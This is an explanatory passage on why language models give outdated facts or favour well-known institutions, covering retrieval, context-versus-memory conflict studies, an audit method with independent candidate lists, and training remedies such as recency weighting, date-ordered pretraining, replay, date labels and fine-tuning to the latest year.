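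Plain retrieval did better on the new facts and much worse on the old ones. The drop probably occurred because the prompt allowed the model to use only retrieved facts and the collection contained nothing from before 2024, not because retrieval damaged the model's knowledge. A test of Chronos with GPT-4o supports this explanation, since removing the step that adds the model's own memories reduced accuracy on the older questions from 64% to 6%.

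The time-aware score contributed less. Without it, GPT-4o's accuracy with Chronos fell by 4 points on questions about one date and by 9–12 points on the harder ones, so much of Chronos's advantage over plain retrieval must come from its other steps.

The test collection consisted of short, dated facts that included the answers. Real searches are harder because the web also contains undated pages and old copies. The test also had no questions about which of two institutions is better, so it shows how retrieval can correct outdated knowledge but not whether it can correct a preference for famous institutions.

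### When stored knowledge resists a document

The right information can reach the model and still fail to change its answer, as in Copilot's reply about the Pope.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, made an early attempt to link this resistance to training text. For each document, they measured how much it changed the probabilities of the possible answers:

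change = Σ P(answer | document, question) × log [P(answer | document, question) / P(answer | question)],

where the sum covers all possible answers. If there are only two and a document raises the probability of one from 10% to 90%, the change is 1.76. If it raises it only to 20%, the change is 0.04. The average over many documents is the susceptibility of the person, place or organization in the question.

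Documents tended to change Pythia 6.9B's answers less when the name had often appeared near the answer in the model's public training text. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.23 between susceptibility and exposure. Exposure was the number of times a name appeared within 50 words of the answer, not its total number of appearances. Susceptibility varied widely among rarely mentioned names and was seldom high among very common ones.

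Newer models usually accept what a document says unless they have already given an answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a sentence that contradicted a fact, for example by naming the wrong director for a film. In one version, the sentence came before the question. In another, it came after the model's own earlier answer in the conversation. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer for the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and the third with the most.

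| Model | Sentence first, obscure | Sentence first, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When the sentence came before the model's answer, the subject's fame made little difference except for Llama. Four of the five models resisted the sentence much more for famous subjects if they had already answered. A system that answers from memory and then searches to check itself may therefore keep repeating an outdated fact about a well-known institution. It is safer to put the documents in the prompt before the model answers, and to start a new conversation if it has already answered.

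Instructions had an even larger effect. All five models gave the document's answer every time when told to use only the document, and 6–71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. But every document in this study was false, so the instruction that would make a model accept a true new fact also made it accept a false one. An operator who uses that instruction needs to check the sources.

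Already knowing about a change may also help a model use the documents, as the Vietnamese study suggested.

### Reading about unfamiliar names

A model may rely on a document and still interpret it less accurately when the names are new. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia passages. They then made ten versions of every passage with invented names, numbers and dates, keeping the structure and reasoning the same.

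All nine models tested did significantly worse on the invented versions when the questions required reasoning and the answer had changed. OLMo 3 7B Think lost 8.1 points and GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0. Familiar material seems to be easier for the models to reason about. Repeating stored facts wasn't the main problem, since they rarely gave the answer from the original passage. A real newcomer is less strange than an invented world, so its disadvantage is probably smaller, but some disadvantage may remain even when the model has a complete and accurate document about it.

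Monaco and colleagues tested how names affect recommendations by asking four models, with search off, to rank five real product pages. They changed only the brand and product names on one page. That page's average position was 3.21 out of 5 with its real names and 3.65 with invented ones. The brand name accounted for about 0.30 of the 0.44-position difference, and the product name for 0.14.

They also signed the page with other real brands, whereas the skincare experiment used only invented rivals. A less popular real brand ranked 0.19 positions above an invented one. A more popular real brand, with at least four times the search volume, ranked only 0.05 positions above the less popular one, and that difference wasn't significant. So when the pages are side by side, whether the model recognizes a brand at all seems to matter more than how famous the brand is. With only 24 questions, the study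 could have missed a small effect of fame.

If this holds for institutions, a young institute with some coverage would be at little disadvantage to a famous one when the model reads the retrieved documents. Most of its disadvantage would come earlier, when the model and the search engine select the candidates.

Better writing didn't make up for an unknown name. Monaco and colleagues rewrote the unknown brand's page with a clearer structure, more fluent prose or a more authoritative tone, without changing its facts. The page gained 0.02 positions on average (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.049). Small differences in quality can overturn a brand preference, so a newcomer would probably gain more from adding real evidence than from polishing its text.

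Finally, a model can add names that the documents don't contain. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank well-known products and brands from retrieved excerpts, 16% of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the excerpts. Among car makers, Toyota was missing from the excerpts in 6% of the rankings where it appeared, and Infiniti in 73%. The model presumably added these names from memory, which it couldn't do for a newcomer it doesn't know.

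When Chen and colleagues also swapped two names throughout the excerpts, ranks shifted by an average of 2.60 places for popular names and 4.63 for obscure ones. They conclude that the model relies more on memory for popular names. But most of the movement probably reflects unstable rankings, which weakens the comparison. Shuffling the excerpts alone shifted ranks by an average of 2.30 and 4.15 places. In a list of ten, a model that relied only on the excerpts would exchange the two names and leave the rest in place, an average shift of only about 0.7 places.

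### Checking a system with an independent list

An operator can find out where a system loses newcomers by supplying the candidates. Suppose a city wants advice on which research institute should study its water supply. The tester first builds a list without the model, for example from a public register of research grants, so that an institute's fame doesn't affect whether it is included. The tester then writes about 150 words of dated evidence for each institute, covering the same topics and period and using similar kinds of sources. If a long record matters for the job, every entry should state the institute's record.

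To help locate the problem, the tester then asks for a recommendation in four ways: with and without the list and its evidence, each with search off and on. Every run should start a new conversation, and the order of the list should vary.

| Result for a strong newcomer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Missing without the list when search is off, present when it is on | The model didn't know or recall it, and search corrected this |
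| Missing without the list even with search on, but does well with the list | The queries, the search results or the ranking left it out |
| Does badly even with the list and search off | The model discounts the evidence or prefers familiar names |
| Does well with the list until search is turned on | Search adds more material about the incumbents |

In the second case, the system's logs can help narrow down the cause. If the newcomer appears in the search results but not among the documents the model read, the ranking removed it. If it never appears in the results, the tester can search for it by name to see whether the search engine has indexed its pages. The logs also show whether the model searched, which Gemini often didn't.

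One run with search on and one with search off aren't enough, because the same question can lead to different pages each time. In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, the average overlap between the sources of two answers to the same question, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.39 for GPT, 0.33 for Perplexity and 0.23 for Gemini. If a newcomer appears in 3 of 10 answers with search off and 5 of 10 with search on, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a difference between 30 and 50 out of 100 very probably isn't.

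## Correcting through training

Search leaves the model unchanged, but a developer who controls training can change which facts the model stores or which of them it gives by default. The main options are to give recent documents more weight, continue training on new web crawls, attach dates to documents, remove old duplicates, or fine-tune the model to answer as of its latest year. The table shows which faults each option could correct.

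| Change to training | Model lacks the newer fact | Model knows it but gives the older one | Model prefers the familiar name |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on recent documents | Helps if the fact is in the text but rare | Should help | Replaces old fame with recent fame |
| Continued training on new crawls | Adds the fact | Should help as new text accumulates | Unknown |
| Dates on documents | Adds nothing | Should help if the question has a date | No effect expected |
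| Removing old duplicates | Adds nothing | May help a little | May narrow the incumbent's lead |
| Fine-tuning to the latest year | Adds little | Helps | No effect expected |

The last column is inference, because the studies behind this table measured factual accuracy or text prediction rather than preferences.

### Giving recent documents more weight

Recency weighting samples newer documents more often than older ones during training. A simple version halves a document's weight each time its age increases by a fixed period, called the half-life. If the half-life is *h* months, a document that is *a* months old has a weight of 2^(−*a*/*h*).

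In the earlier example, a predecessor appeared in 1,000 documents a month for 96 months, and the successor has appeared in 2,000 a month for the last 6. Adding up the weights gives

predecessor's total ÷ successor's total = (2^(−6/*h*) − 2^(−102/*h*)) ÷ (2 × (1 − 2^(−6/*h*))).

| Half-life | Predecessor : successor |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 8 : 1 |
| 5 years | 4.7 : 1 |
| 2 years | 2.5 : 1 |
| 12 months | 1.2 : 1 |
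| 6 months | 1 : 2 |

The two are level at a half-life of about 10 months.

This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the model's answers follow the weighted counts. A document about the "former director" adds to the predecessor's count even though it is evidence that the predecessor has left, and nobody has yet shown that mention counts cause models to give the older name. The weights also need reliable dates, since using crawl dates would count an old copy of a page as new.

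The right half-life depends on how fast the institution changes. Suppose a university president serves for ten years and every president gets the same monthly coverage. With a 12-month half-life, a new president overtakes the old one after 12 months, a tenth of the term. But if an association elects a new chair every year, the same half-life and equal coverage leave each new chair behind the previous one for the first seven months of a one-year term.

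Shortening the half-life would help with the association but would discard more of what the model could learn about slow-changing matters. Even at 12 months, a thousand documents from ten years ago count for about as much as one written today. That matters little for learning who runs the university, but the model might not learn the founder's name if most of the writing about the founding is old. A developer could set different half-lives for news and for history instead of one for the whole training text, though a single web page often contains both.

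The evidence favors a mild shift toward recent text. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained each model on a single year of web text. The models predicted text from nearby years best, and did worse on later years than on equally distant earlier ones. They then compared training on all the web text up to a given year with training on only the last five years of it. The recent text usually led to better predictions of the next year's web pages and biomedical abstracts, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. The researchers therefore recommend showing the model older documents less often instead of dropping them.

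They also tested choosing between the two mixtures by which one did better on the latest year's text in the relevant subject. This gave the right choice for the following year 97% of the time. For web text, choosing by results on five-year-old material was right only 51% of the time, about chance. A developer who wants a model to be current about institutions should therefore choose the half-life using recent questions about institutions.

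The balance of pretraining text matters because later training may not make up for old text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports on 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The models performed worse when their pretraining text and the test material came from different times, and fine-tuning didn't overcome the loss.

### Showing documents in date order

Developers normally shuffle the training text, so a model trains on pages from every year throughout the process. They could instead start with the oldest crawl and end with the newest, which would help recent facts override older ones without discarding any text.

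In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in 6-billion-parameter models, each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. They wrote more than 7,000 questions about facts that change, such as who coached a team or chaired an organization in a given year. The wrong options came mainly from neighboring years, so a model that favored past officeholders would lose points.

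The shuffled model did best on facts from around 2015 and 2020. On facts from 2024 it did little better than guessing, which would give about 25%, although its training text included crawls from that year. Fabre and colleagues suggest that old facts had an advantage because they recur across many crawls. The model trained in date order correctly answered 38.6% of the questions about 2024 and 32.4% of those about 2020. Its final version had seen a year of text that the shuffled model hadn't, but this probably doesn't fully explain its better results on recent facts, because each earlier version also did best on the year just before its own training ended. The two models scored about equally on tests of general ability.

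The training also weakened the model's knowledge of older facts, and Fabre and colleagues couldn't find a way to avoid this. When they mixed text from 2020 into the last stage of training, the model recovered a little older knowledge but did worse on facts from 2021 to 2025. Averaging the weights of the yearly versions didn't help either.

The test is a limited measure of how well the model handles newcomers. Every question named a year, so the results don't show which officeholder the model would name if the question gave no year. The questions also covered only popular subjects, and popularity still made a large difference among them. Answers were scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. When the final model wrote its own answers about 2024, it scored about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects and 0.10–0.15 for the bottom half.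 A model can therefore remain ignorant of obscure institutions even when training in date order makes it more current about famous ones.

Text used late in training may also affect the date a model treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues inferred a current year from the verb tenses models preferred, and found that this year shifted when the mix of text changed between stages of pretraining.

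### Updating a model month by month

Retraining a model from scratch for every update is expensive, so a developer may prefer to keep training the existing one as new web crawls arrive. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this with 114 monthly crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first month, then on each later month in turn. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the crawls up to its cutoff.

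They scored each model by its perplexity relative to a model trained on all 114 months together. When the updates used only new text, the model forgot older material, and its perplexity on earlier months averaged about 8.5% above the reference. Replay, which mixes old documents into each update, reduced this excess to 0.7% when half of each month's training used the new crawl and the other half was spread evenly over all the earlier ones. Making the weight changes smaller over time removed the remaining excess.

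With both measures, the updated model matched the retrained series on old text and beat it on current text. Reusing one model instead of starting again seven times cut total computation by a factor of 2.6. However, the updated model had seen twice as many tokens as the last retrained model. When the token counts were equal, its perplexity on older months was still about 2.5% above the reference.

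The best amount of old text to replay depended on the subject. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) relative to the reference model, measured on material from about the same time as each version.

| Material | No replay | Half old text | Equal amounts from every month so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2% | +3.3% | +12.6% |
| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | +4.6% | +6.7% | +9.1% |
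| NumPy documentation | +7.3% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Mathematics questions | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |

PyTorch, a machine learning library, came out in 2016, long after NumPy. Replay devotes part of every update to crawls from before PyTorch existed, which can't teach the model anything about it. Those early crawls did contain much of the useful text about NumPy and mathematics. A young institution is like PyTorch in this respect, so an update that protects knowledge of old universities may slow the model's learning about a new one.

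Li and colleagues also tried recency weighting within replay. Half the text in each update came from the newest month, and each older group of ten months contributed half as much as the group after it. On material from about the same time as each model version, this weighting did better on PyTorch than a mixture of 70% new text and 30% old, but slightly worse on Stack Overflow and mathematics. Results on NumPy were mixed. They recommend a fixed share of about half new text, or slightly more, as a compromise that avoids doing badly on any one subject.

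A separate test covered names in Wikipedia passages that had changed, which is closer to the problem of a new officeholder. Replay made little difference there. The model often made its best predictions for a given month's passages years after training on that month's crawl, so the crawl from the month of a change may not be enough to teach the model about it.

These results concern how well the model predicts text. A model can become better at predicting articles about a new director and still name the old one when asked who the director is. Li and colleagues also prepared factual questions, but their models answered too few correctly to show a clear trend. In the earlier comparison with retrieval, the model learned many new facts through fine-tuning, but retrieval still worked better.

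### Removing old duplicates

In the two-leader example, old copies of web pages raised the predecessor's lead from 8:1 to 12:1. Removing every extra copy brings it back to 8:1 but no lower, because the remaining documents are all different. Deduplication alone can therefore correct only the part of the imbalance that copying caused.

Removing duplicates can also backfire. When an organization replaces its director, it may change only the name on its web page. Software that compares new pages with old ones may treat the updated page as a duplicate and delete it, leaving only the page with the predecessor's name. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month by default, partly because of this risk. A developer who removes them across months should keep the newest version of each page.

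In a further experiment, Li and colleagues removed text that repeated material from up to ten months of crawls. When half of each update was old text, the model's excess perplexity on changed Wikipedia passages fell slightly, from 2.9% to 2.6%, but on NumPy documentation it rose from 3.9% to 9.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter filter left too little text on rare subjects. Such a filter could also leave too little text about a new institute that few sites write about, since repeated descriptions may be most of what the model has to learn from.

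### Putting dates on documents

A developer can also put a date at the start of each training document, so that the model learns which facts belong to which period. In the two-leader example, the 12,000 documents dated within the last six months mention only the successor. When a question includes the current date, the model can use that association, and it can still use the 96,000 older documents to answer questions about the past. Dating documents therefore avoids the main drawback of recency weighting, which is that the model loses old knowledge to make room for new.

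The idea of training models on dated text comes from *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). Models trained this way were easier to update because the dates kept new facts separate from old ones. Updating one took a thirtieth of the training steps needed to retrain from scratch, with similar performance and no loss of older knowledge. Those models were small by current standards. In 2025, Li and colleagues still listed adding dates to documents as future work.

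A plain question such as "Who is the director?" has no date, so the model has no cue to select the recent documents. Research on other kinds of labels suggests that this could be a serious weakness. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages in which the researchers controlled every label. Models trained with labels did worse when the prompt was short and gave little context, because they had become worse at inferring the information the labels would have supplied. With longer prompts, the disadvantage disappeared.

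Mixing in unlabeled text may reduce the problem. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes training models on documents labeled with their web addresses for the first 90% of training and on plain documents for the last 10%. Without that last stage, the models did worse when the prompt had no label. A developer who labels documents with dates could do the same, preferably with recent documents in the last stage, and have the software add today's date to each question.

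The precision of the label may matter too. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a model trained with detailed labels needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Those labels were web addresses and quality scores, so the result doesn't show whether a full date would work better than a year. Even the year is uncertain for many web pages.

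*TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate component of the model on each period and switches off those trained on periods after the date of the question. This keeps later facts out of answers about the past, and the resulting models handled changing facts better than others of similar size. However, a question about the present leaves every component on, so this rule alone doesn't stop older components from supplying the predecessor's name.

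### Fine-tuning to the latest year

If a model already knows the newer fact, a developer can try to make that fact its default answer without teaching it anything new. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts as of 2019.

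They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version on 5,000 questions paired with their 2022 answers. No training or test question mentioned a date. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, against the 2022 answers and against whichever year's answer fitted best.

| Llama 2 70B | Answers for 2022 | Answers for any year since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt with the year and dated examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
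| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned to the latest year known for each question | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning the model to 2022 raised its score for that year by 62% in relative terms. Its score for answers that were correct in any year hardly changed, so a larger share of its historically correct answers were current. This is what one would expect if the training changed which of its stored answers the model gave.

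The choice of training examples supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times with the year in the prompt, and kept the questions where its answers came closest to the correct one for 2022. They therefore trained the model mostly on answers it could already produce. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and test questions that resembled the training questions didn't improve more than others. Fine-tuning the model on answers from random years didn't make it more current, so practice with the question format wasn't the cause of the improvement.

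This also explains why the method can't supply a fact that is missing from the weights. Training on the answer to one question doesn't teach the model who took over at an unrelated organization. It may even do harm, since a model trained to give 2022 answers that aren't in its weights could learn to guess. The version in the last row of the table reduces this risk. For each training question, Zhao and colleagues found the latest year for which the model could answer correctly, then trained it to state that year before answering. Its answers were slightly less current, but it gave the most answers that had been true at some point. For institutions, the stated year also helps readers see that the officeholder may have changed since.

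Fine-tuning can also make a model less current. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 on an older, widely used set of questions, its answers shifted toward 2017, probably because many of the answers in the set dated from around then. A developer who trains a chatbot on old question sets could therefore unintentionally teach it to name former officeholders as current ones. Replacing outdated answers in those sets is an easy precaution.

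The gains were larger for popular subjects, so the method may help least where newer facts are already hardest to recall. The test also left out young institutions, because each table had to cover every year from 2010 to 2023. It therefore shows that fine-tuning can get a model to name the new leader of an old organization, but not whether it can get a model to name a new organization. A score of 27.9 is also low, and most answers for 2022 were still wrong after the correction. This fits the finding in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that fine-tuning doesn't make up for old pretraining text.

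### Reaching a preference for the familiar name

A preference between two known institutions is harder to correct, because the model may have every relevant fact and still give too much weight to fame. Changes to the training text can affect this fault, since evening out how often countries appeared weakened the early reliance on frequency in small models. Recency weighting also changes the balance of mentions, but by date rather than merit.

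The incumbent described earlier had 1,000 mentions a year for 20 years, and the newcomer had 3,000 in the last year. Without weighting, the incumbent has 6.7 times as many mentions as the newcomer. With a 12-month half-life, the newcomer's weighted total is 1.5 times the incumbent's. If the model responds to exposure as strongly as in the earlier example, where *w*ₙ was 0.4, it would choose the incumbent over an equally good newcomer 68% of the time without weighting and 46% with it.

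Whether the weighting gives a fair result depends on the numbers. Suppose a publicity campaign had brought the newcomer 30,000 mentions in its first year. Without weighting, the model would choose the newcomer 54% of the time. The 12-month half-life would raise that to 75%, strengthening a preference that comes from publicity alone, since the two are still equally good.

No published 2025 or 2026 study of recency weighting or dated documents appears to have tested this. Thomas and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured mainly text prediction and performance on specific tasks, and Fabre and colleagues measured factual accuracy and general ability. A better test could use existing models. Fabre and colleagues trained theirs in yearly stages and released the versions from each year. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes another series with a separate cutoff for each year and reports results on general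 tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

A tester could give every yearly version of the model the same two descriptions, one under an old institution's name and one under a young institution's, and swap the names as before. If the young institution wins more often in later versions, its growing presence in the training text is a likely reason. Later versions may also differ in how well they process the descriptions, so the test should include pairs of institutions whose coverage barely changed over those years.
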